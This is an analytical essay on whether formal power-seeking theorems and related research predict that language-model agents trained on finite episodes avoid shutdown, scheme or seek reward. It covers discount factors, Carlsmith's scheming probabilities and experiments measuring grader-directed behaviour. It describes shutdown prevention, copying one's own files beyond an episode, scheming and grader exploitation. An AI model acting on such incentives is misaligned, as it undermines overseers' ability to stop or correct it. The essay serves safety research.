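When γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end of a run, that reward counts in full from the first turn. An agent in this setting resembles the farsighted agents in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but those theorems differ in what they require of the horizon. Some hold at every discount factor. The one about shutdown concerns average reward per step over an endless future, and whether it applies to a finite episode depends on how we model the episode's end.

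### Optimal policies and "most" reward functions

The theorems apply to MDPs with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and the reward depends only on that state. They also assume the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. The theorems define it by counting the ways to reassign a given reward function's rewards among the states. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), illustrates this with playing cards. Box A holds one card and box B holds two. An agent values the three cards at 10, 5 and 0 points and takes the best one. There are six ways to assign those values. The card in box A gets the 10 in two of them, and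 a card in box B gets it in four, so the agent chooses box B under most permutations.

In the theorems, one action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. Every permutation counts equally, regardless of how likely a designer would be to choose it.

Turner and colleagues use an environment with eight states as their main example. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Going left or right leads into a room that the agent can't leave, where it passes through an entrance state and then moves between two inner states. In the right-hand room it can stay in either inner state, but in the left-hand room it can stay only in the lower one, because the upper one sends it back down at the next step.

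### What holds at every discount factor

Going right tends to be optimal over going left at every γ from 0 to 1 because the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. If we match the two entrances, the two upper states and the two lower states, every route through the left-hand room has a counterpart on the right that visits the matching states at the same times. When a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matched states makes right better. This pairs each permutation of the rewards that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least as many permutations favour right as favour left.

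This is their Proposition 6.9, and its condition on timing is strict. The copy has to be equally quick, because a route that reaches the same kind of state one step later has a different discounted value. Proposition 6.6 is a similar result about power, which Turner and colleagues define as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here V*_R is the best value the agent can achieve under reward function R, and the average is over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 and the lower state of the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, for every γ. The POWER of the lower state on the left falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because an agent that prefers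 the upper state can spend only every other step there.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't imply shutdown avoidance in this environment because there is no equally quick copy of shutdown, meaning another state that the agent can enter in one move and never leave. The agent has to pass through a room's entrance before it can settle anywhere else. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of these arguments, Thorstad (2026) sets aside the average-reward result to keep the mathematics simple, then writes that left tends to be optimal over shutdown at any discount rate.

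A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose one of the eight states has a reward of 0 and the other seven have a reward of 1. If the 0 is on the shutdown state, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't. If it is on the left-hand entrance or the lower left state, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't. In the other five cases, both are optimal. So at every γ between 0 and 1, shutting down is better than going left in two cases and worse in one.

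### What holds for average reward

The result about shutdown requires the average-reward criterion. Under this criterion, only the states that the agent keeps visiting forever matter, so a delay in reaching them doesn't lower its average reward. By Theorem 6.13, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and that neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single lasting state, such as shutdown. If the agent can reach other lasting states, it tends not to end up in that one.

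In the count above, switching to average reward removes the penalty for a 0 at the left-hand entrance, because the agent passes through it only once. Shutdown and left then win one case each, which is consistent with the theorem.

An earlier version of the paper covered only rewards drawn independently from the same distribution for every state. In its example, a grid has 11 possible lasting states, one of which represents shutdown, and 10 out of 11 reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If the agent will be shut down unless it takes preventive action, the same fraction favours prevention, however complicated the action is. The result applies to Blackwell optimal policies, which are optimal at all γ close enough to 1.

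POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at every γ sufficiently near 1. The theorems don't specify how near γ must be.

However, an action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because for most of them the position with more POWER is a detour.

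The earlier version, which assumed independent rewards, extended the result about optimal behaviour to γ near 1. The final version covers all reward functions and leaves that extension to future work. The extension can't hold for every reward function, because shutdown beats left by two to one in the count above even at γ = 0.999999. This obstacle disappears when rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, because exact ties like those between the seven 1s then have zero probability.

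Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Turner argues informally that an agent with a million dollars and two years can reach many more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months, so getting the money and the time should be better for most goals. This argument depends heavily on the horizon, because an agent that discounts steeply gains little from the extra time.

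### Stopping now or waiting for more options

A simpler example shows how fast the tendency weakens as γ falls. An agent can stop now and get one particular outcome, or wait k extra steps and then choose the best of n other outcomes. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent receives no reward while it waits.

Let X be the reward for stopping and M the best of the n others. Waiting is optimal if γᵏM is greater than X. A uniform X falls below any given number between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that number, so the chance that waiting is optimal is the average of γᵏM. The average of the best of n uniform rewards is n/(n+1), which gives

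$$P(\text{waiting is optimal})=\gamma^k\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The table uses k = 100 and n = 9. Its last two columns change the rewards but keep the delay and the number of options.

| γ | Uniform rewards, none on the way | Uniform rewards, also on the way | Only one outcome has any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
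| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the original example (second column), two thirds of reward functions favour stopping at γ = 0.99, and two thirds favour waiting at γ = 0.997. Extra options can't make up for a long delay, because no reward exceeds 1. Even with a million outcomes to choose from, only 37 per cent of reward functions favour waiting at γ = 0.99. With many options, the share that favours waiting is close to γᵏ, where k is the delay in steps. It falls to one half when the delay equals the half-life, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 231 at γ = 0.997. With nine options, it falls to one half a little earlier, at about 58 and 196 steps.

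The third column lets each outcome last forever and pay its reward at every step, and gives the states on the way uniform rewards of their own. The waiting agent then earns half a point per step on average until it arrives, and the chance becomes

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{2}+\gamma^k\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This share is never below one half, so waiting never has the smaller count at any γ. An agent that collects points as it goes, as in most Atari games, can have a reason to stay in play even with a short discount horizon.

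In the last column, one of the ten outcomes earns a point and the rest earn nothing. For any γ above 0, it is optimal to go to that outcome however late it comes, and it is one of the nine later outcomes in nine out of ten permutations. If nine outcomes each earn a point and one earns nothing, stopping at once is optimal in nine out of ten permutations, for every γ below 1. Whether most permutations favour keeping options open therefore depends on how common good outcomes are, as well as on the discount factor.

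If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and the agent receives none while it waits, the discount factor's half-life is the longest delay at which a large number of extra options is worth waiting for more often than not.

| Training | γ | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on Hopper | 0.99 per step | 0.55 s |
| DQN and Rainbow, Atari | 0.99 per step | 4.6 s |
| MuZero, Atari | 0.997 per step | 15 s |
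| Agent57's most farsighted policy | 0.9999 per step | 7.7 min |
| OpenAI Five, end of training | about 0.9998 per step | 9.7 min |
| ProCredit, discounted version | 0.95 per turn | 13 turns |
| InstructGPT | 1 | until the reply ends, at most 1,000 tokens |
| Language-model agents with an undiscounted outcome reward | 1 | until the run ends, often 10 to more than 100 turns |

In the last two rows, discounting sets no limit at all and the end of the episode sets the only one.

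### Two ways to model the end of an episode

The average-reward theorems describe an agent that continues forever, but a training episode ends, so to apply them we have to specify what the model does after the last step.

We can let the final state repeat forever. Turner and colleagues treat Pac-Man this way. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a lasting "game over" state that shows the final configuration. Suppose a run reaches its final state z after T steps, and its rewards up to then add up to C. The average reward over N steps is

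$$\frac{C+(N-T)\,R(z)}{N},$$

which approaches R(z) as N grows. If R(z) is the outcome reward, a policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes the undiscounted outcome reward. A coding agent trained at γ = 1 on whether its final program passes the tests therefore has the kind of objective that Theorem 6.13 requires, although its run may last only 64 turns. The state has to include the number of turns left, which it does if it contains the whole transcript.

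The theorem then applies within the episode. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of final results, and one set contains a copy of the other along with further results. Most permutations of the rewards favour the action that leads to the larger set, even if reaching those results takes the whole run. But the results are fixed when the episode ends. The model keeps the finished program in state z forever only to give the final result all the weight, and it doesn't represent what happens to the real program afterwards.

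The other convention is to send every run to a single end state with zero reward. The total reward C stays the same, but the average over N steps is C/N, which falls to zero for every policy as N grows. Every policy is therefore average-optimal, including one that shuts down on the first turn. The theorem compares long-run outcomes, and here there is only one, so it is vacuous. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that its results are poorly suited to such environments.

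Both conventions describe the same training. If the outcome reward arrives on the last step, the same policy earns the highest undiscounted total under both. But average reward depends on the final result under only one convention, so the theorem applies under that one and is vacuous under the other.

Treating all the training episodes as one endless task, with the environment resetting after each, would change the objective. The corridor robot earns 0.5 points per move by going left for the near delivery and 0.2 by going right for the far one. With instant resets, going left every time gives the best long-run average. Training at γ = 1 gives no action credit for rewards in later episodes, so it maximizes the undiscounted return within each episode, which favours going right.

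### When the options are only texts

InstructGPT's limit of 1,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ replies, only one of which is empty. If each finished reply is a lasting final state with its own reward, the theorem implies that ending the reply at once is optimal in about one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ permutations of those rewards.

The same reasoning applies after a complete and correct answer, where stopping leaves only one possible text but writing another token leaves many longer ones. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by about 50,000, the size of the vocabulary, so more than 99.99 per cent of possible replies reach the 1,000-token limit. Under most permuted reward functions, the optimal reply to any question, including "What is the capital of France?", is therefore 1,000 tokens long.

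Nearly all of those long replies are gibberish, and a reward model that preferred one of them would be useless. The mathematics is correct, but a preference for continuing to write has little to do with power in the ordinary sense, because writing another token keeps more texts available without making it any harder for an engineer to switch off the server.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as an action. If the whole reply is a single action, as in the bandit description, each action leads directly to one final text, so none keeps more options open than another. The objective is unchanged, but there is no longer an early stop to avoid.

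### Training that falls short of the optimum

Turner's dissertation extends the results to policies that aren't optimal. It requires the decision procedure to be "retargetable", which roughly means that if some setting of the parameters makes the procedure choose from box A, permuting that setting can make it choose from box B. In reinforcement learning, the parameters could be the reward function and the procedure the whole training run. An agent that picks a card at random also satisfies the condition, because it already chooses from box B two times out of three. An agent that always takes the card in box A, whatever the rewards, doesn't satisfy it.

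This removes the need for an optimal policy, but the horizon still matters. Suppose a designer swaps the rewards of two outcomes 1,000 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the swap changes the return by 0.004 per cent of the difference between the two rewards. If the task also has nearer rewards, noise in training will probably hide the change, and the agent will learn the same behaviour. Such a training run is retargetable over nearby outcomes but hardly at all over distant ones. At γ = 1, the objective includes the full change, though credit assignment still has to connect the outcome to the early actions that led to it.

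*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) presents this extension. It conjectures that if a procedure approaches one with power-seeking tendencies as it runs longer, it already has those tendencies after some finite time. The paper also cautions that its results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. One case it sets apart is a system whose decisions are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. A chatbot would be such a system if its training could redirect it to any text but took no account of what the text later causes.

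### Whether counting permutations predicts anything

Thorstad argues that counting permutations is a poor guide to behaviour. In a variation on the eight-state environment, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and most permutations favour entering it.

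Suppose an agent maximises average reward, rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent has nine lasting outcomes besides shutdown. A single shutdown state is then best with probability 1/10. If we replace it with a Dreamland of 91 states, any of which the agent can stay in, Dreamland contains the best outcome with probability 91/100. If the counting argument predicts behaviour, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states. If a capable agent would treat all those states as much the same as being switched off, the number of states doesn't tell us how it will behave, and the original argument no longer supports its conclusion either.

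This is a strong objection to any forecast that relies only on the number of states. As the chatbot example also shows, every count requires someone to decide which outcomes differ enough to receive separate rewards.

Thorstad's other argument about counting is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. An agent shuts down if it assigns 3 points to shutdown, 2 to each inner state on the left, 1 to each inner state on the right and 0 to the rest. If the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand states were swapped, it would go right, but it would then be a different agent. The swap is relevant to agents that people will actually train only if training could easily have produced the swapped values. The model can't establish this because it contains no training process.

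Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in the earlier version of their paper. They give examples of rewards that people would plausibly choose, such as one for each time an agent cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine. A switched-off agent can't earn any of these, so staying on seems optimal for all of them, without any need to count reward functions. This is a better argument for ordinary tasks, but it assumes there is more reward to come. An agent rewarded for one cup of coffee, in an episode that ends when the cup is full, loses nothing if someone turns it off afterwards.

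Thorstad argues that even if the theorems predict shutdown avoidance, they don't establish that agents would disempower humanity. In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that position in order to help people. Predicting a catastrophe would also require showing that agents pursue options so strongly that they would accept the permanent loss of human control. Turner and colleagues offer that step only as a conjecture about resources.

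Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim in a setting that resembles outcome-based training. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and it maximizes the expected value of that outcome without discounting. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does and more. The more powerful position is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

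Survival fits this definition fairly well. A destroyed agent can't affect anything further, while a surviving one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing. Gathering information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But both arguments leave out any delay in reaching the extra option. If there is a delay and γ is below 1, an agent that waits can no longer get the immediate outcome at its full value, so the later set of options doesn't contain the earlier one.

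Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Which of two positions gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that likes every outcome but one does better in the first position, with an expected value of 1 against 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, with 0.25 against 0.11.

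This problem shrinks when an agent can gain nearly complete control, because almost any goal is then easier to achieve. Tarsney concludes that the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of such control, and that it may be uninformative about agents in a world where many others also hold power. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random. The horizon limits the argument further, since an agent whose run ends after an hour can't reach near-total control that takes ten years to obtain.

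### Shutdown during an episode and after it

Suppose a coding agent has a probability p of fixing a bug if it can finish its run, and a probability q of being shut down first. Success earns an undiscounted reward of 1 and a shutdown earns 0, so the expected return is p(1−q). If the agent can prevent the shutdown without lowering p, the return rises to p. The training objective therefore favours preventing the shutdown. This argument doesn't require counting permutations or rewarding survival itself.

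If prevention adds j turns, it is worthwhile when

$$\gamma^{\,j}>1-q.$$

If the risk of shutdown is 10 per cent, the agent should spend at most two turns preventing it at γ = 0.95 and at most ten at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it can spend any number of turns, as long as enough remain to fix the bug.

The incentive to avoid shutdown depends on how the training code treats an interrupted run. If the code handles the shutdown as a timeout and bootstraps from an accurate critic, the shutdown doesn't lower the return used for training, on average. GRPO has no critic to bootstrap from, so developers who use it have to either score the interrupted run as a failure or leave it out of the update. Only scoring it as a failure penalizes the actions that came before the shutdown.

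The agent also needs some way to affect the shutdown during training. Pac-Man can avoid ghosts, which is that game's equivalent of staying on. The earlier version of the Turner paper states that optimal policies for simulated games don't seek power in the real world. Similarly, if a coding environment never includes a shutdown that the agent can influence, no run earns extra reward for preventing one.

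A shutdown after the episode does not affect the return. Once the agent has received its point for passing the tests, the return is 1 whether the operators switch the model off a second later or leave it on for ten years. A count over all permutations would include reward functions that give more for final states in which the agent is still running, but a reward for passing tests does not depend on whether it is.

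Some actions, such as an agent copying its own files to another machine, could affect only what happens after the episode. If γ is below 1, spending a turn on this slightly lowers the return by delaying the reward. If γ = 1, and the agent has turns to spare and faces no other penalty, copying the files doesn't change the return, so a policy can be optimal whether or not it makes the copy.

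## Whether a model trained on short episodes can have long-term goals

A model may come to care about what happens after an episode ends, even if its training ignores everything after that point. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that this is the likely result. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers could easily teach a model to deceive them without meaning to. But Shah said they won't run reinforcement learning on tasks that take a year. The tasks might last "a week or a month at most". Shah's default prediction is therefore a model that takes every chance to get a high score by the end of that time, by cheating if necessary.

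Shah thinks a plan to take over the world needs a goal with a much longer horizon than this. Most reported cases of scheming by current models don't change Shah's mind. Some look like role-play of an evil AI from science fiction, and in others the model is defending an arguably good value.

Shah doesn't treat the argument as a proof, because deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones. "I don't think we have an argument that rules it out", Shah says. Shah doesn't expect this by default, but finds it plausible enough to work on preventing it.

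Besides short episodes, the argument assumes that training removes goals that extend past the end of an episode, and that models learn to pursue reward.

### Goals that training never tests

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. One example is an agent that collects gold coins and gets its reward after ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within the next ten minutes, or coins over all time. Either goal leads it to pick up every coin within reach, so both earn the same reward, and training on that reward does not favor the shorter-term goal.

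The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent can give up coins now for more coins later. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training discourages writing it. Training therefore selects against a goal that extends beyond the episode when pursuing it reduces reward within the episode, but the goal can survive when it doesn't.

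How quickly training removes such a goal depends on how often the conflict comes up. Suppose that the number of coins per episode has a standard deviation of 3, and that in one episode out of a thousand the agent can give up one coin for a benefit after the episode ends. For the loss of one coin to equal two standard errors, the learner needs about 144 of those rare episodes, half with each choice, or about 144,000 episodes in total.

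Developers can speed this up by offering such choices often and penalizing the agent for investing in the future. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, provided they do it before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might decline the later coins to keep training from changing its goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

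There are also reasons to expect a model to develop long-term goals even if the reward doesn't favor them. The essay *Non-myopia stories* points out that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than one that stops at 11:59 pm today. Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time in hours or days. If training limits it to 100 clicks per task, it may learn to finish within 100 clicks without learning to ignore what happens next week.

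However, some goals have no horizon to extend. A model might care whether its answer is honest, which is a property of the answer itself, and be indifferent to the answer's later effects. Carlsmith also warns against inferring too much from humans. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, yet some people try to affect the world a trillion years from now. But many other thoughtful people choose short-term goals, and AI safety researchers who care about the distant future may overestimate how natural that concern is.

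Training might also lengthen a goal because a model with a long-term goal would have a reason to cooperate with training and score well. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily produce such a goal this way, since it changes a model in small steps and each step has to improve the reward. A person who mostly wants to spend time with family wouldn't start caring about the distant future after a tiny change to the strength of some brain connections. And stretching a model's goal from one hour to two may bring no benefit if the model still can't escape retraining in that time. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a network with billions of parameters are unreliable.

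Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has been trained with ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith also suggested that shorter tasks could reduce the risk, agreeing with Shah about the direction of the effect.

### Where an episode really ends

Engineers usually choose a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, as the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes this "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode", which is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because consequences after 1 July can't affect any update, but it can be much shorter.

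The difference matters for Shah's figure of a week or a month. Suppose a coding agent's run lasts an hour, and its developers wait a month to see whether its program causes any failures before they assign the reward. The incentivized episode then lasts a month. Developers who want a model to be good at long projects have a reason to wait for such results, although waiting slows down training. Bootstrapping at a timeout can also extend the objective past the end of a run, as it did for the one-legged robot that hopped for two hours.

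Quick feedback can also favour long-term goals if the person giving it considers long-term effects. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will eventually attract. A model that learns to forecast user growth and uses its forecasts to pick features will score well. It then chooses actions based on their expected effects months later, even though it received every reward the same day. The reward depends on the programmer's forecast rather than the number of users the feature actually attracts. As long as the model's forecasts match the programmer's, the scores can't be used to tell whether the model's goal is to gain users or to win the programmer's approval.

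The discount factor sets weights for the steps within an episode, but standard algorithms define no weight for the next episode. Suppose a model learned to discount by γ per step and kept doing so after a 100-step episode ended. The table shows how much of its total weight, measured from the first step, would fall after the episode's end.

| γ per step | Weight beyond the 100-step episode |
|---|---|
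| 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |
| 1 | practically all |

Language models are usually trained with γ = 1. If a model's goal kept that discount factor past the end of the episode, it would give distant outcomes the same weight as near ones. But a model may not learn anything like a discount factor. If it had parameters that controlled its planning horizon, and planning past the end of the episode reduced its reward at all, gradient descent would tend to shorten that horizon.

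The question comes up again in deployment, where there may be no reward and no clear episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. A model that seeks reward within its episode can't do much to disempower people if the episode covers a small task, but it has far more time to do so if it regards its whole deployment as one episode. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work for "hours, days, or even weeks", and warns that this persistence gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

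A long-term goal could also first appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that this might happen by chance, through an unusually ambitious assignment, or because seeking reward makes little sense where nobody gives any. If copies of the model share memory or context, the goal might need to arise only once to spread among them. The length of the training episodes wouldn't limit the time horizon of such a goal.

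### Selection across episodes

Even γ = 0 doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
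|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the reward at the next step. An agent that discounts by γ should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that maximizes only the current reward should defect every time.

A basic policy-gradient method learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of the agent in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. An agent that cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher score when agents are chosen for copying.

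Q-learning, which estimates a separate value for each action, sometimes failed the test without any population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Defecting has a half-point advantage, but the agent's estimates didn't reflect it. The agent couldn't observe its previous action and usually repeated it, so its estimate for defecting came mostly from steps that followed another defection, where the reward is −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0.

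Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender trained to predict clicks. Its suggestions could change users' interests and drive some users away. With population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, but its users' interests also changed more, which made the users easier to predict. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent.

They also tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefit of its actions. This mostly restored defection in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work well for the recommender.

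The prisoner's dilemma agents had a single adjustable parameter, so the experiment is evidence about learning algorithms but very weak evidence about the goals of large models. Language-model developers do select across episodes in a loose sense when they compare training runs, adjust settings and keep the versions they like. Carlsmith thinks this selection is too weak compared with gradient descent to matter much. Picking the best of 16 runs, for example, provides only four bits of information, while gradient descent adjusts all the parameters thousands of times.

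Selection between models could still favour some long-term motives. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes a possible "influence-seeker", a model that wants to keep affecting how the AI behaves in deployment and will give up reward to do so. This gives it a reason to be patient that a model seeking a high score this week lacks. If developers discard models that visibly chase reward, they may end up keeping an influence-seeker.

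### Whether models pursue reward at all

Shah's default prediction also assumes that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that it usually doesn't. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, the update doesn't strengthen any thoughts about reward.

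High reward during training doesn't reveal a model's goal either. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a target, and the target is always the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the target and seeking red things. Turner expects agents to care mainly about things that correlated with reward in training, and to care less, if at all, about reward itself.

Turner's argument weakens the case for expecting a takeover by a model that wants to maximize reward forever. It also weakens the case for expecting a model's goals to stop at the end of the episode. For example, a robot that has come to care about clean rooms may still care about them after its last reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but Turner had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Turner also allows that training on a broad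 mixture of tasks could strengthen a model's thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common.

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make language models more sensitive to what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed.

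They then asked both copies to write code and measured

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{share using the style}_{\text{grader likes it}}-\text{share using the style}_{\text{grader dislikes it}}.$$

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the other authority would have a gap of −100 points.

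The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

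To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. That version had a mean gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results support Shah's expectation that training produces reward-seeking and count against a strong reading of Turner's essay, but they don't show how far ahead the model looks. The gap would be large whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some longer-term goal from retraining. The researchers note that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

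### What the theorems say about learned goals

The theorems about optimal policies take the reward function as given. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead consider all the goals an agent could have learned. They represent each goal as a reward function and call it training-compatible if the trained agent acts optimally for that function in every situation it met during training.

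They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always had the coin at the far end. The training fit two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin. The corridor robot's training also fit more than one goal.

The theorem applies when a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards there had no effect on training, so we can rearrange them and the goal still fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly makes continuing optimal. When this works for n states, at least n times as many rearrangements favour continuing as favour shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90 per cent of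 the goals that strictly favour one option favour continuing.

The swap works if the agent's expected number of visits to the state, discounted by γ, is greater than 1. For a state that the agent reaches on move d and never leaves, the condition is

$$\gamma^{d-1}+\gamma^{d}+\gamma^{d+1}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma}>1.$$

| Moves to reach the state | Lowest γ at which the swap works |
|---|---|
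| 1 | any γ above 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

Krakovna and Kramar assume a high discount factor, but γ has to be close to 1 only if the state is far away. At γ = 0.99, the condition holds for any such state within 459 moves.

The threshold is low because the agent in this model receives the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the shutdown state lasts forever and the agent receives its reward at every step. With that change here, both sides of the comparison contain a factor of 1/(1−γ), and the guarantee fails at every γ below 1 for a state two or more moves away.

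The result doesn't require a long-term goal either. Suppose the agent cares about only the next H steps and weights them equally. If it reaches a lasting state before the last of those steps, it can visit that state more than once, so the same swap works. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown while its goal lasts, but it doesn't establish how long the goal lasts.

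The theorem's other assumptions are harder to accept. It requires all rewards to be at least zero, but an agent whose learned goal subtracts a point for every step might prefer to shut down at once. It also treats every goal compatible with training as equally likely, but a network is unlikely to value unfamiliar states at random. In the new levels, for example, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end because that had worked before. Even so, the theorem partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the original argument leaves out training, since it counts only goals that training hasn't excluded.

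*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* doesn't use a discount factor in its main theorem. If each setting that makes a decision procedure choose from set A has n rearrangements that make the procedure choose from set B, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

The choice of outcomes sets the horizon. In the paper's main example, a reward function scores the screen that an agent sees at step 1,000 of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. Step 1,000 comes a little over a minute into play at the usual rate for Atari agents. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of rearranging the rewards among the screens make leaving the room the best choice.

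A learning algorithm has this tendency only if it can discover the other rooms. DQN never left the first room, so rearranging the rewards in the others would not have changed its behaviour. Algorithms that explore better are easier to redirect by changing the rewards, and are therefore more likely to leave the first room. By the same reasoning, if training episodes end at step 1,000, changing the rewards for screens at step 2,000 has no effect on training. The paper speculates that training a capable agent with different rewards would give it different internal goals, but the theorem doesn't show whether those goals would extend past the last rewarded step.

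### Plans inside OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five can be used to compare the horizon in training with the foresight of a trained network. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks, called decoders, to predict later events in a game from OpenAI Five's internal state. Different decoders predicted when the agent would destroy a tower, which part of the map a character would reach, and when the agent's team would lose a building to the enemy.

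Each decoder's training target was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step. A minute before the event, it was about 0.61. If the event came after the end of a 34-second training segment, the target used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the segment, as in the training of OpenAI Five's win predictions.

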